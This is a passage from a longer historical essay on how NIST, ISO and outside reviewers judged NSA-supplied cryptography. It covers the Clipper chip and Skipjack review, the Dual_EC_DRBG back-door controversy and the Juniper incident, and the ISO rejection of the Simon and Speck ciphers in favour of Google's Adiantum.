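In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls and other communications while letting police with a court order listen in. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy of that key between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of every call the chip sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's own key. To listen in, police would obtain the two halves of the chip's key, reassemble it and use it to decrypt the key for the call.

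The cipher inside the chip was Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified as secret. It had an 80-bit key and encrypted each 64-bit block in 32 steps. Users of DES could at least read and test the algorithm, but users of Clipper would have neither the design nor the reasons for it. The chips also resisted tampering, so buyers could not easily check what was in them.

To answer the obvious suspicion, the President directed that respected experts from outside the government should see the details and publicly report their findings. NIST invited eleven people. They would need security clearances and could publish their conclusions, but not the workings of the cipher. Six declined, and five accepted:

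- Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory
- Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University
- Stephen Kent of the technology company BBN, who already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers
- David Maher of AT&T, who was working on a telephone security device that would contain the chip
- Walter Tuchman, who had led the DES team at IBM and now worked for a company called Amperif

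### What the panel could test

The panel met for three days in June 1993 and three more in July. It published *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) on 28 July, just over five weeks after the first briefing.

Skipjack's designer gave the reviewers a complete description of the cipher, the history of its design and the reason for each feature. The reviewers could therefore hear reasons that the public could not. They also ran their own tests on an NSA supercomputer, and NSA staff helped write the programs. Brickell specified a set of tests, and Denning refined them after asking Hellman, the critic of DES, for suggestions. According to the *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993), the first set examined how soon a chain of encryptions begins to repeat. Skipjack behaved as a random function would, and its output showed no correlation with the key or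 the message.

Denning also studied Skipjack's structure and concluded that differential cryptanalysis would be no faster than trying every key. The panel found no sign of weak keys. Skipjack also lacked the symmetry that Lexar had pointed out in DES. Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers that protected classified data and found the similarities reassuring.

The reviewers acknowledged that they had not done a full evaluation like the NSA's own or the one DES had received, which would have taken many person-years. They therefore concentrated on the NSA's account of its design process. The agency told them that Skipjack used building blocks dating back more than forty years, that the design went back to 1987, and that dozens of evaluators had tried to break it, many for at least a year.

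### What the panel concluded

Brickell and colleagues concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by brute force in the next 30 to 40 years and no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

The panel based its brute-force estimate on DES. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer, so if the price of computing halves every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 2029, 36 years later, as breaking DES cost in 1993. The panel found this comforting because nobody had yet demonstrated an ability to break DES. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke DES in 1998 with a machine that, on the panel's assumption about prices, would have cost about $2.5 million in 1993. Many governments could have afforded that, so a government could afford to break Skipjack well before 2029.

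The second conclusion was stronger than the evidence supported. Tests for randomness catch mistakes, but a cipher with a hidden trap door could pass them all. Only studying the cipher's structure could have exposed a trap door, and the reviewers had a few weeks to do that, with close help from the designer. Otherwise they relied on the NSA's account of how hard it had tried to break its own cipher.

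Suppose a review panel would find a planted weakness half the time and would never condemn a sound design. A favourable verdict then doubles the odds of good faith. An overseer who began at 4 to 1 would move to 8 to 1, raising the probability of good faith from 80% to about 89%. If the panel would catch only one planted weakness in five, the probability would rise to just over 83%. The verdict is some evidence of good faith in either case, but its strength depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a problem and report it. Readers can judge that only from the reviewers' independence, time and access, a difficulty that also affects outside reviews of AI companies' claims.

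Critics of the panel's independence complained that it was small and that the government had picked it. The employers of Brickell and Maher had a stake in good relations with the government or in the chip itself. The six refusals may have skewed the panel further, if those who most disliked Clipper were more likely to decline. In the panel's favour, its members put their names to a public verdict that later events could prove wrong, and they reported that NSA staff had readily provided whatever they asked for. Their profession did not shun them for it. The following year Kent chaired the panel that wrote *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994), a report on encryption policy for the Association for Computing Machinery, and both Denning and Diffie served on it.

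### After declassification

The Defense Department declassified Skipjack in June 1998, which allowed cryptographers to check the panel's verdict. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon published an attack on a version with 31 of the 32 steps. They identified differences between messages that the cipher could never produce, and ruled out every key that would have led to one. Their attack was only slightly faster than brute force and did not work on all 32 steps. As late as 2009, researchers studying the cipher knew of no attack on the full version that was faster than brute force.

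The panel's second conclusion held up, though with only one step to spare. Either the NSA had judged very precisely how many steps were needed, or it had not known about this kind of attack and was lucky. The third conclusion also held up, since publication did not lead to a break.

This was weaker confirmation than SHA-1 received. Chabaud and Joux found the flaw that the rotation had fixed, and thus the NSA's reason for it. With Skipjack, the only evidence was that cryptographers had looked for a trap door and not found one, as with the S-boxes in the 1970s. But by 1998 there were many more cryptographers with much better methods, and exposing an NSA trap door would have made any of their careers.

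Both confirmations came too late to help NIST, the overseer, which had to decide on Clipper in 1994 and on the hash function in 1995. Outsiders' discoveries in 1998 could only inform the next decision about the NSA's advice.

### The escrow system

Many critics thought the argument about the cipher missed the point, because anyone who could obtain the escrowed keys, or copy or tamper with the chips, could read messages without breaking Skipjack. NIST used the same fact in its defence, arguing that a trap door would be superfluous since the authorities could get the keys with a court order. That was a reasonable answer about the police, but a less convincing one about an intelligence agency that might prefer not to ask a court.

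The panel agreed that users' security depended on the whole system, including how the keys were stored and how they were protected after the police received them. Critics worried most about the escrow system, but parts of it were still being designed, so the panel left these questions to a final report. Its favourable verdict covered only the cipher, which worried critics least.

The escrow system did have a flaw. In 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use Clipper's encryption without letting the government get the keys, as Kostyuk and Landau describe. His result also undermined one of the official reasons for keeping Skipjack secret. The panel had explained that publishing the cipher would let people build compatible devices without the access field for the police, but Blaze got round that field while the cipher was still secret.

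### The NSA's standing by 2000

After 1998 cryptographers had good evidence of the agency's skill. It had found and repaired a flaw in its own hash function years before anyone else published the flaw, and its secret cipher had survived outside cryptographers' first attempts to break it. They still found its work hard to understand. In eWEEK's *New Research Casts Doubts About SHA-1's Effectiveness*, Schneier called the agency's work "alien technology" that arrives without explanation.

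The critics of Clipper had never doubted the NSA's skill. NIST received 320 public comments on the proposal to make Clipper a federal standard, and 318 opposed it. NIST approved it anyway in February 1994. According to Kostyuk and Landau, this was one of the disputes in which the NSA had overridden NIST's own staff, but to outsiders NIST seemed to be ignoring the public and adopting standards that did not necessarily protect privacy. Skipjack was found to be sound four years later, but this did little to change that impression because it didn't affect the question of who should hold the keys.

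When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, cryptographers were wary of what the NSA might do behind the scenes. NIST had to consider whether anyone would trust the new standard if an NSA cipher won. The NSA did not enter one, and in 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers.

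## The constants of Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST chose the successor to DES in an open competition, and its standing among cryptographers rose. It prepared its next important standard, a set of four random number generators, with the NSA and largely out of public cryptographers' sight. The NSA supplied one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG (DRBG stands for "deterministic random bit generator").

### How the generator worked

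A generator of this kind keeps a secret number, called its internal state. When a program asks for random bits, the generator computes a new state from the old one, then an output from the new state. Internet protocols send some of this output openly and use some as keys. Nobody who sees an output should be able to work out the state, since anyone who knew the state could calculate every later output, including the keys.

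Dual_EC_DRBG did both calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point to itself repeatedly amounts to multiplying it by a whole number. Computers do this quickly even when the number has 78 digits, but there was no practical way to recover the number from the result. The constants were two fixed points on the curve, P and Q. The generator multiplied P by its state to get the next state. It multiplied Q by its state to get the output.

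P and Q lie on the same curve, so some number *d* links them:

P = *d* × Q

Nobody can find *d* from the two points alone, but a person who made one point from the other would know it. That person could use *d* to compute the next internal state from an observed output, and so predict all later outputs. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, call *d* a skeleton key that is mathematically guaranteed to exist, and add that an honest designer would not have kept it.

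Testing the points could not show an overseer whether their maker had kept *d*, because the points would look exactly the same if the maker had thrown it away or never known it. The only useful evidence was how the maker had produced them.

### Three standards bodies and one proposal

The generator first appeared in a draft by a financial industry standards committee accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The committee started work on random numbers in 1998 but made little progress until 2003. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined that year, recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the work became mainly a US government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some help from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The committee's drafts were not public, which made it hard to get comments from academics. Kostyuk and Landau add that few universities belonged because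 membership was expensive.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was writing its own standard at the same time, and its draft did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same constants that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005.

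NIST took its own text from the ANSI draft too. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator at a NIST workshop in July 2004. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Johnson acknowledged that it was slow but said it offered "increased assurance", because its security rested on a single well-studied mathematical problem. Bernstein and colleagues report that several NSA employees took part in the workshop but did not present the generator, and that none of the workshop documents named a designer. The finished NIST standard listed two authors, both from NIST. *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) quotes Kelsey's later statement that the constants came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA".

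A small group of people wrote one draft, and two of the three bodies that approved it (ANSI, ISO and NIST) largely copied that draft. A company might reasonably have counted the approvals as three separate checks, but further endorsements add assurance only if each endorser has examined the design independently.

### Kelsey's question about Q

Kelsey was not a specialist in elliptic curves and said so. In an internal draft, he described the generator's security, added "I'm really blowing smoke here", and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. Earlier in the draft, he had suggested "one of the NSA guys".

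On 27 October 2004 he emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that P was a standard point that anyone could look up, and that Q was, in essence, the product of a random secret number. Q could also have been made the same way as P, Johnson wrote, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

Johnson had given Kelsey almost all the important information. Anyone who knew the random secret number could use the back door, and the idea that the NSA had blocked would have made it much harder for the designers to know such a number. Kelsey forwarded the message to a colleague, and nothing came of it. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood its significance at the time.

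The reply was stronger evidence than an ordinary refusal to explain. An honest agency might have seen no need to replace constants it knew to be sound. It is much harder to think of an honest reason to forbid someone to mention a safer method, and Bernstein and colleagues could not think of one. The designers of DES kept quiet to protect an unpublished attack, but the method here was close to one in an existing ANSI standard. However, Johnson's account is second-hand, and the NSA has not explained the instruction.

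Others soon discovered the danger independently. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian company specialising in elliptic curves, took part in the ANSI discussions. In January 2005 Certicom applied for a patent that described the back door, ways of using it to give the authorities access, and ways of avoiding it. Brown later said he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly". Certicom did not draw attention to the application, which appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the generator. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same problem to the ANSI committee in 2005.

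The NSA responded with its assurance that the constants had a "secure, classified" origin and its argument about existing devices. It added that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own constants, so NIST put instructions for doing so in an appendix. But the standard advised against following them because it said other constants might be weak, and only products that used the NSA's constants could be certified. The standard did not mention where those constants came from or what their maker might be able to do.

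### The bias in the output

NIST published its draft in December 2005 and allowed six and a half weeks for comments. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was biased. He thought the bias had a modest practical effect but was unacceptable in a slow generator whose main attraction was its mathematical foundation. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved on his result and called the generator insecure.

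The obvious repair was to discard more bits of each output. This would also have made the back door impractical to use, though nobody had yet discussed the back door in public. Felten reports that the NSA said the repair was unnecessary and that NIST accepted this. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the comment deadline, but NIST considered and acted on comments from Johnson that were also late.

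Because of the bias, NIST could have closed the back door by holding the generator to the same statistical requirement as the other three. It could have done so without accusing anyone, or even knowing that the back door might be there. The NSA's resistance to this harmless repair was also a warning sign.

NIST approved the standard in June 2006, with Dual_EC_DRBG unrepaired.

### The public warning in 2007

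In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow gave a short talk at Crypto, a large annual conference, on the possible back door. They did not accuse anyone of planting one. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* never to use the generator. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, so it was keeping the algorithm.

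This reply was probably true, but it should not have reassured anybody, because if the NSA had kept *d*, the only evidence would have been a confession or a leak. By the time of the reply, Johnson's email had been in NIST's files for three years. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and another of the experts who reported to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, called the answer evasive and thought NIST should have found out who generated the constants and told the public.

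NIST had also revised the generator in March 2007, with the stated purpose of protecting earlier output if somebody stole the internal state. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a website that collects research on the generator, the back door in the 2006 version was difficult to exploit if users mixed in extra data, and the revision removed that obstacle. Researchers described this effect only years later. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have served the stated purpose better. The official reason may have been sincere, but anyone who judged the change by that reason alone would have missed its most important effect.

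By the end of 2007 most cryptographers considered Dual_EC_DRBG dead. But the cr.yp.to blog (2014) reports that NIST issued 73 certificates for products containing it between July 2008 and March 2014. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, encryption software that RSA Security sold to other developers.

Certification is poor evidence that a generator was used. The certified version of OpenSSL, a popular free encryption library, included Dual_EC_DRBG, but a bug made the self-test fail whenever anyone turned the generator on. Bernstein and colleagues infer that probably nobody ever used the generator in that version. The bug got through a certification process that required products to use the NSA's constants.

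### The disclosures of September 2013

On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents described a programme called SIGINT Enabling, whose aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The *Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness found in 2007. It said the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on ISO, and had privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse".

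NIST reopened the standard for comment five days later and soon advised everyone to stop using the generator. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in BSAFE. NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015.

RSA denied that it had knowingly made a secret deal to put a flawed generator in its products. It said that it had chosen the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that it had relied on NIST to settle the doubts that arose in 2007. NIST had in turn relied on the NSA, which had made the constants, so each overseer could point to another party that seemed better placed to judge.

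Richard George, the former official who had talked about the NSA's work on the S-boxes, gave the fullest defence of the agency. In May 2014 he said the NSA had wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. He had also told the standards-writers that others could use any constants they liked. His account fits what the agency told NIST in 2005, but not the reported payment to RSA, since an agency that wanted the generator only for itself had no reason to pay a company to give it to commercial customers. His account also doesn't explain the instruction to Johnson.

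In early 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC_DRBG as soon as researchers discovered the potential trapdoor, and he called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say whether the NSA had kept the secret number.

### What remains unproved

Nobody outside the NSA has produced *d*, and nobody can tell from the constants whether their maker kept it. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers replaced the constants in several widely used software libraries with ones whose linking number they knew, and recovered the keys. Their work showed that a back door of this kind was usable, but not that the NSA had used it. The following month, George mistakenly argued that no critic had generated their own constants and shown that the attack worked in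 real life.

The case against the agency is therefore circumstantial. It supplied the constants, blocked the safer method, opposed a repair, reportedly paid for wide adoption, and had a programme for weakening standards. Ronald Rivest of MIT, who also took part in the review, called it "almost certain" that the standard contained a back door for the NSA. Each circumstance could be innocent, but it would be a strange coincidence if all of them were.

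NIST's role is less clear. Felten thought its staff had believed in good faith that there was no trapdoor. Preneel found the staff's account plausible and called NIST negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. The outside experts had mostly seen summaries instead of original documents, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting.

### How NIST went wrong

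By 2005, mathematics alone had shown that the design could contain a trapdoor. NIST's staff asked whether it actually did, and to answer that they had to judge the NSA's intentions, which they had no good way of doing.

Refusal would also have done very little harm. The standard had three other generators, all much faster, and only owners of devices that already used Dual_EC_DRBG needed it. Other users would gain almost nothing from it even if it was sound, and they could lose all their secrets if it was corrupted. The acceptance threshold was therefore close to 100%, so even a small suspicion should have been enough to refuse it. Refusing the NSA's hash correction in 1994, by contrast, would have meant keeping a faulty algorithm.

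The NSA's record gave NIST some reason to trust it. By 2005 outsiders had confirmed that both the S-boxes and the hash correction made users safer. Those cases showed that the agency would protect Americans from attacks that others might discover, but not that it would give up access that it thought only it could use. The short DES key suggested that it would keep such access.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives four causes of the failure. NIST depended on the NSA for expertise it lacked, the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism, a member of that committee championed the generator, and NIST kept poor records. Felten adds that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and the others think harmless. NIST was supposed to use its own judgment afterwards, but its staff were short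 of time and took too much of the ANSI text for granted.

NIST treated the appendix on alternative constants as the remedy. Such an option passes the decision to users, who know even less than the overseer. To use it, they would have had to go against the standard's advice and give up certification. Kelsey reports that the option seems never to have been used. It also allowed a dishonest manufacturer to choose constants that gave it a back door. Preneel pointed out that the appendix called for verifiable points, but that NIST's document referred to the method without describing it.

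The argument about existing devices was weak too. Unlike telephones, which must use the same cipher to communicate, random number generators do not have to share constants, so NIST could have recommended new ones without disturbing any device that used the old ones. A party can create an argument for accepting its proposal by getting it into use early. Felten notes that some companies had begun to use the ANSI version while the committee was still drafting it, and that others then cited their products as a reason not to change it.

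### Verifiable generation

The method the NSA blocked was a form of verifiable generation. The chooser publishes a string called a seed, puts it through a hash function, and turns the output into a point by a fixed rule. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Nobody can steer a good hash function towards a chosen result, so the chooser cannot produce a point whose relation to P it already knows.

This would have been easy for an honest proposer. The calculation is quick, and Felten wrote that NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to choose new constants. Random S-boxes would have made DES weak, but cryptographers believed that Dual_EC_DRBG was secure with random points, apart from the bias. The NSA therefore had no secret tests to apply to the points and no design principle to protect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that NIST could have kept the old Q as a non-recommended option, so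 that owners of existing devices would not have to change them.

Verifiable generation protects less when the chooser may know of a flaw that others do not. NIST's standard for digital signatures recommends fifteen elliptic curves that the NSA generated, some from seeds. NIST has checked that the seeded curves follow from their seeds, but it could not say how many seeds the NSA tried. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million seeds, kept one that gave a weak curve, and published it with a correct calculation.

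There is no evidence that this happened. Researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough to make the search practical, and Preneel says most experts believe the curves have no back door, though Rivest would still replace them. Fixing the rule first and then taking the seed from a public random process, such as a draw anyone can watch, would remedy the problem by giving the chooser only one try.

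Trying many seeds would not have worked for the constants of Dual_EC_DRBG. A million seeds would have produced a million possible values of Q, but the chooser would not have known the linking number for any of them.

Felten preferred to change the generator so that no choice of constants could give anyone a back door. An irreversible final scrambling step would have hidden the internal state even from someone who knew *d*. The overseer would then not have needed to know how the constants were chosen, and users would also have been safe from dishonest manufacturers. However, the protection works only if every product carries out the extra step correctly.

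### The Juniper incident

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewall software. Companies and governments used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices. A team led by the computer scientist Stephen Checkoway compared successive versions of the software.

Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls since 2008, with its own Q instead of the NSA's, and had never shown how it generated that point. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, and needed to change little else. Whoever knew the secret behind the new Q could decrypt traffic that passed through the firewalls. More than three years passed before Juniper announced that it had discovered the change.

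Juniper had said in 2013 that its customers were safe because it used its own constants and passed the output through a second generator. The second generator was meant to give much the same protection as the scrambling step that Felten later recommended. Checkoway's team found that a programming error made the software skip the second generator and release the raw output.

Rivest had described the NSA's back door as one that only its creator could use, provided that the NSA kept its secret. The cr.yp.to blog called that doubtful, since half a million contractors held top-secret clearances, and said that other organisations presumably already had the secret number. No public evidence shows that anyone stole it. The Juniper intruder did not need the NSA's number, because the design let anyone who could replace a constant create their own back door.

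### NIST's reforms

In 2014 the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told NIST that it could seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had only a handful of cryptographers at the time, and Rivest suggested it have about forty.

NIST promised to hire more staff, name the NSA wherever it had been an author or contributor, require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA designed, answer every public comment publicly, and keep proper records. NIST (2015) also announced that it would train its staff in the new procedures. NIST adopted the final rules in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment.

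Rivest proposed a stricter test, in which NIST would ask the NSA whether any existing standard would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the agency knew about it. If the NSA refused to answer, NIST would assume that every standard with significant NSA input was tainted and plan to replace it, unless the standard had a security proof that cryptographers accepted. The NSA could have answered without revealing its reasons. But NIST would still have had to trust the answer, and an agency willing to plant a back door would presumably be willing to deny it.

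Kelsey doubted that the new procedures would be enough to prevent another such case. He put more weight on independent expertise, a different culture at NIST, and recognition that well-funded attackers were trying to weaken standards from the inside. Naming the NSA as an author, for instance, shows its influence, but someone still has to understand the mathematics and be willing to object.

### Why trust in NIST recovered

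After the disclosures, some governments and companies wanted to write their own encryption standards. Nearly ten years later, Kostyuk and Landau found that no credible alternative to NIST had emerged. Cryptographers from many countries were again working with the agency, notably on encryption that could withstand quantum computers.

They attribute this partly to NIST's history. NIST had cooperated with academic cryptographers for about fifteen years before 2013, and the competition to replace DES had shown that it could run an open process and accept a foreign design. Industry saw it as an "honest broker" that favoured no company or country. NIST also admitted its mistake quickly. Felten observed in 2014 that cryptographers believed NIST had neither wanted the trapdoor nor knowingly allowed it, and were willing to be convinced that the agency had changed.

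The other part of the explanation is that no other organization could take NIST's place, as Kostyuk and Landau concluded after considering European bodies and private groups. This makes the recovery harder to interpret, because people may keep using an institution they do not fully trust if they have no alternative. However, the researchers who helped test NIST's new algorithms did more than keep using it, since nobody obliged them to help.

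The NSA did not benefit from this recovery, as it discovered when it asked ISO to adopt two of its ciphers.

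## The refusal of the Speck cipher

In June 2013 the NSA published two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices too small or cheap to run the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that had replaced DES. It released both designs in full and asked outsiders to analyse them, a step it described as "almost unprecedented" in *Algorithms to Support the Evolution of Information Assurance Needs*. The Snowden disclosures followed three months later. When the United States proposed the ciphers to ISO in 2014, the experts judging them knew that ISO had already adopted Dual_EC_DRBG.

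### What the NSA offered

Simon suits purpose-built chips and Speck suits software. Each family has ten versions, with different block and key sizes. In *Simeck Family*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2015) give 2,000 logic gates as the usual limit for a lightweight cipher. They set out to design one smaller than Simon, which suggests that Simon was the benchmark for small ciphers.

Speck has no S-boxes. It splits a block into two halves, *x* and *y*, and repeats a short round that uses only addition, rotation and XOR:

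*x* becomes ((*x* rotated right by 8) + *y*) ⊕ *k*

*y* becomes (*y* rotated left by 3) ⊕ the new *x*

Here *k* is a number derived from the key, different in each round. The strongest version, Speck128/256, encrypts 128-bit blocks under a 256-bit key in 34 rounds.

Ordinary processors do these operations quickly. Biggers (2018), a Google engineer, compared ciphers on an older type of phone processor that has no special instructions for AES. Speck128/256 decrypted about 70 megabytes a second, while AES with a key of the same length decrypted about 19. LEA, the alternative Biggers took most seriously, decrypted 50.

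Biggers also contrasted Speck with Dual_EC_DRBG, noting that Speck's only "magic numbers" are its rotation amounts, 8 and 3. Two rotations of a 64-bit word allow only about 4,000 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible S-boxes for DES. The 8 also has a clear purpose, because some processors can rotate faster by whole bytes. Biggers got a 20% speedup that way.

### The missing explanation

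The designers also had to choose the number of rounds. Each extra round makes a cipher slower but harder to attack. If the NSA knew an unpublished attack, it could have chosen enough rounds to stop every public attack but not its own. Nobody could rule this out by inspecting the design, so critics wanted to know how the agency had chosen the round counts.

Designers normally publish a rationale with a new cipher, listing the attacks they tried and the strength they expect. Other researchers can then skip the attacks that the designers have ruled out, and can tell how serious a new attack is. The NSA published no security analysis with Speck in 2013. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a blog post from the Berlin business school ESMT, calls such an analysis "mandatory best practice".

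The designers summarised their rationale in Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2015), *SIMON and SPECK*, but ISO's experts kept asking for more. In June 2017 the designers gave a longer account in Beaulieu, Shors and colleagues (2017), *Notes on the design and analysis of SIMON and SPECK*. They wrote that they had aimed for a security margin similar to that of AES. The security margin is the share of a cipher's rounds that the best attack cannot reach, and the designers put it at about 30% on average and above 25% for every version.

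Critics on the committee calculated lower security margins by adding up all the advantages that the designers conceded to an attacker. By their count, most versions of Simon had margins between 12.5% and 27.8%, and no version of Speck had more than 18.2%. The critics were estimating how far attacks might go, while the designers had counted published attacks. The designers replied that their 50% allowance was a deliberately cautious upper limit. In February 2018 they changed it to 25%, citing published research and internal analysis that they did not release.

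The critics also complained that the security discussion mostly repeated outsiders' findings. In one place the designers cited a paper as if it supported a defence used in Speck, although the paper's main result was a way around that defence. Biggers was more satisfied and thought many competing lightweight ciphers came with less justification than Speck.

### The votes at ISO

At ISO, technical experts discuss a draft until they think it is ready, and then national standards bodies vote on it. A two-thirds majority can be enough at this stage, but ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues. Two of the NSA designers of the ciphers edited the draft, so the informed party was in charge of answering objections to its own proposal.

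Germany and Norway objected to Speck from the start, while Russia and the United States supported it. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the designers argued that it was not their job to provide a rationale. Witnesses told Reuters that NSA officials also questioned the critics' expertise (Menn, 2017, *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*). The German delegate Christian Wenzel-Benner then emailed dozens of cryptographers for support. He asked how anyone could expect companies and citizens to rely on algorithms from a source that had compromised an ISO standard a few years earlier.

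The NSA agreed to give up the smaller versions. A cipher with shorter blocks starts to repeat itself sooner, and the repetitions leak information. This happens after about 100 megabytes of data with 48-bit blocks and about 34 gigabytes with 64-bit blocks. The editors dropped the 48-bit versions in 2016 and all versions with blocks shorter than 128 bits in 2017. Opponents noted that the NSA had mostly used the dropped versions to advertise the ciphers' efficiency.

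| National ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The proposal fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority in the first ballot and passed by one vote in the second. The NSA later stressed, correctly, that a solid majority had supported the proposal each time. But 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, and many national bodies lack the expertise to judge a cipher, so they approve proposals by default.

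The second ballot could have settled the matter. At the next meeting, in Berlin in October 2017, critics asked the NSA's editors whether the agency had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. This was weak evidence of bad faith, because even an honest agency has reason to refuse. If it answered only when the answer was "no", any later refusal would suggest a "yes". The committee nevertheless decided that serious opposition remained, and ordered a third ballot.

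After that ballot failed, 16 countries met in Wuhan in April 2018. Eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained. The working group explained that the designers had refused requests for more information, and that the dispute was harming ISO's reputation and its other projects. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality.

The NSA partly answered the Berlin question after its work on the proposal ended. In *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper*, it attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and said it had certified the strongest versions for protecting national security systems. The certification is better evidence than the attestation because, as with the revised hash function, the government was trusting its own secrets to the design. But Curtis Dukes, who had led the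 NSA's defensive division, told Menn that his unit had not developed the ciphers and that there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed them.

A proposer who fails with one overseer can try another, even within the same organisation. The NSA had more success with a different ISO committee, the one for automatic identification. In November 2018, seven months after the Wuhan vote, ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in a warehouse or open doors. In *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, the NSA argues that tags have so little circuitry and power that they are hard to protect in any other way. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024.

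### Google's change of plan

Android had required most new phones to encrypt their storage since 2015, but it exempted devices that ran AES at 50 megabytes a second or less. These were mainly cheap phones for developing countries, and anyone who stole one could read its data. In February 2018 Biggers told Linux developers that Google planned to use Speck on such phones, and supplied the code.

Jason Donenfeld, another Linux developer, objected on the day he heard about the ISO decision. Google was free to ignore ISO. Biggers replied that Linux includes ciphers from many sources and that Speck would replace "no encryption", and he asked what Donenfeld would use instead. Donenfeld (2018) wanted "something more cryptographically justifiable" but did not name a cipher.

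In August Google decided not to allow Speck on Android. The news site LWN, in *Adiantum* (2019), attributed the decision to opposition to the cipher's NSA origins. Biggers stood by his technical assessment, partly to head off speculation that Google had found a back door. In the same exchange, which Biesheuvel (2018) quotes, the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o called the arguments about Speck "purely political". Donenfeld then removed the code from Linux, noting in the commit message that nobody had ever used it.

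Google's replacement was Adiantum. Disk encryption must turn 4,096 bytes of data into exactly 4,096 bytes of encrypted data, which leaves no room to store the fresh number that ChaCha, the fastest available cipher, needs for every message. Adiantum calculates that number from the data. It hashes nearly the whole block, mixes the result into the last 16 bytes, and encrypts those 16 bytes with AES. ChaCha uses the result to encrypt the rest of the block. Adiantum then hashes that encrypted data and mixes the second hash into the 16 bytes. The slow AES step happens only once per block, so it adds little time.

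In *Adiantum*, Crowley and Biggers (2018) measured decryption speed on a low-end phone processor. The table gives processor cycles per byte, so lower numbers are better. HPolyC was an earlier, simpler version of Adiantum.

| Method | 4,096-byte blocks | 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adiantum | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| HPolyC | 13.6 | 18.7 |
| Speck128/256 | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| AES-256 | 58.6 | 60.1 |

Adiantum thus needed a third fewer cycles than Speck on blocks of the size that modern phones use. To get this speed, Google cut ChaCha from its usual 20 rounds to 12. With 20 rounds, Adiantum would have taken 14.7 cycles, still slightly fewer than Speck.

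Adiantum also required less trust in its designers. Crowley and Biggers proved that it is secure if ChaCha and AES are, and both had already been through years of public analysis. When Biggers introduced HPolyC, he said that it contained no back door, then told readers "You don't have to trust us", because anyone could check the proof. Speck's designers could not have offered such a proof, because Speck is a basic building block, like AES, and cryptographers can only test a building block by trying to break it.

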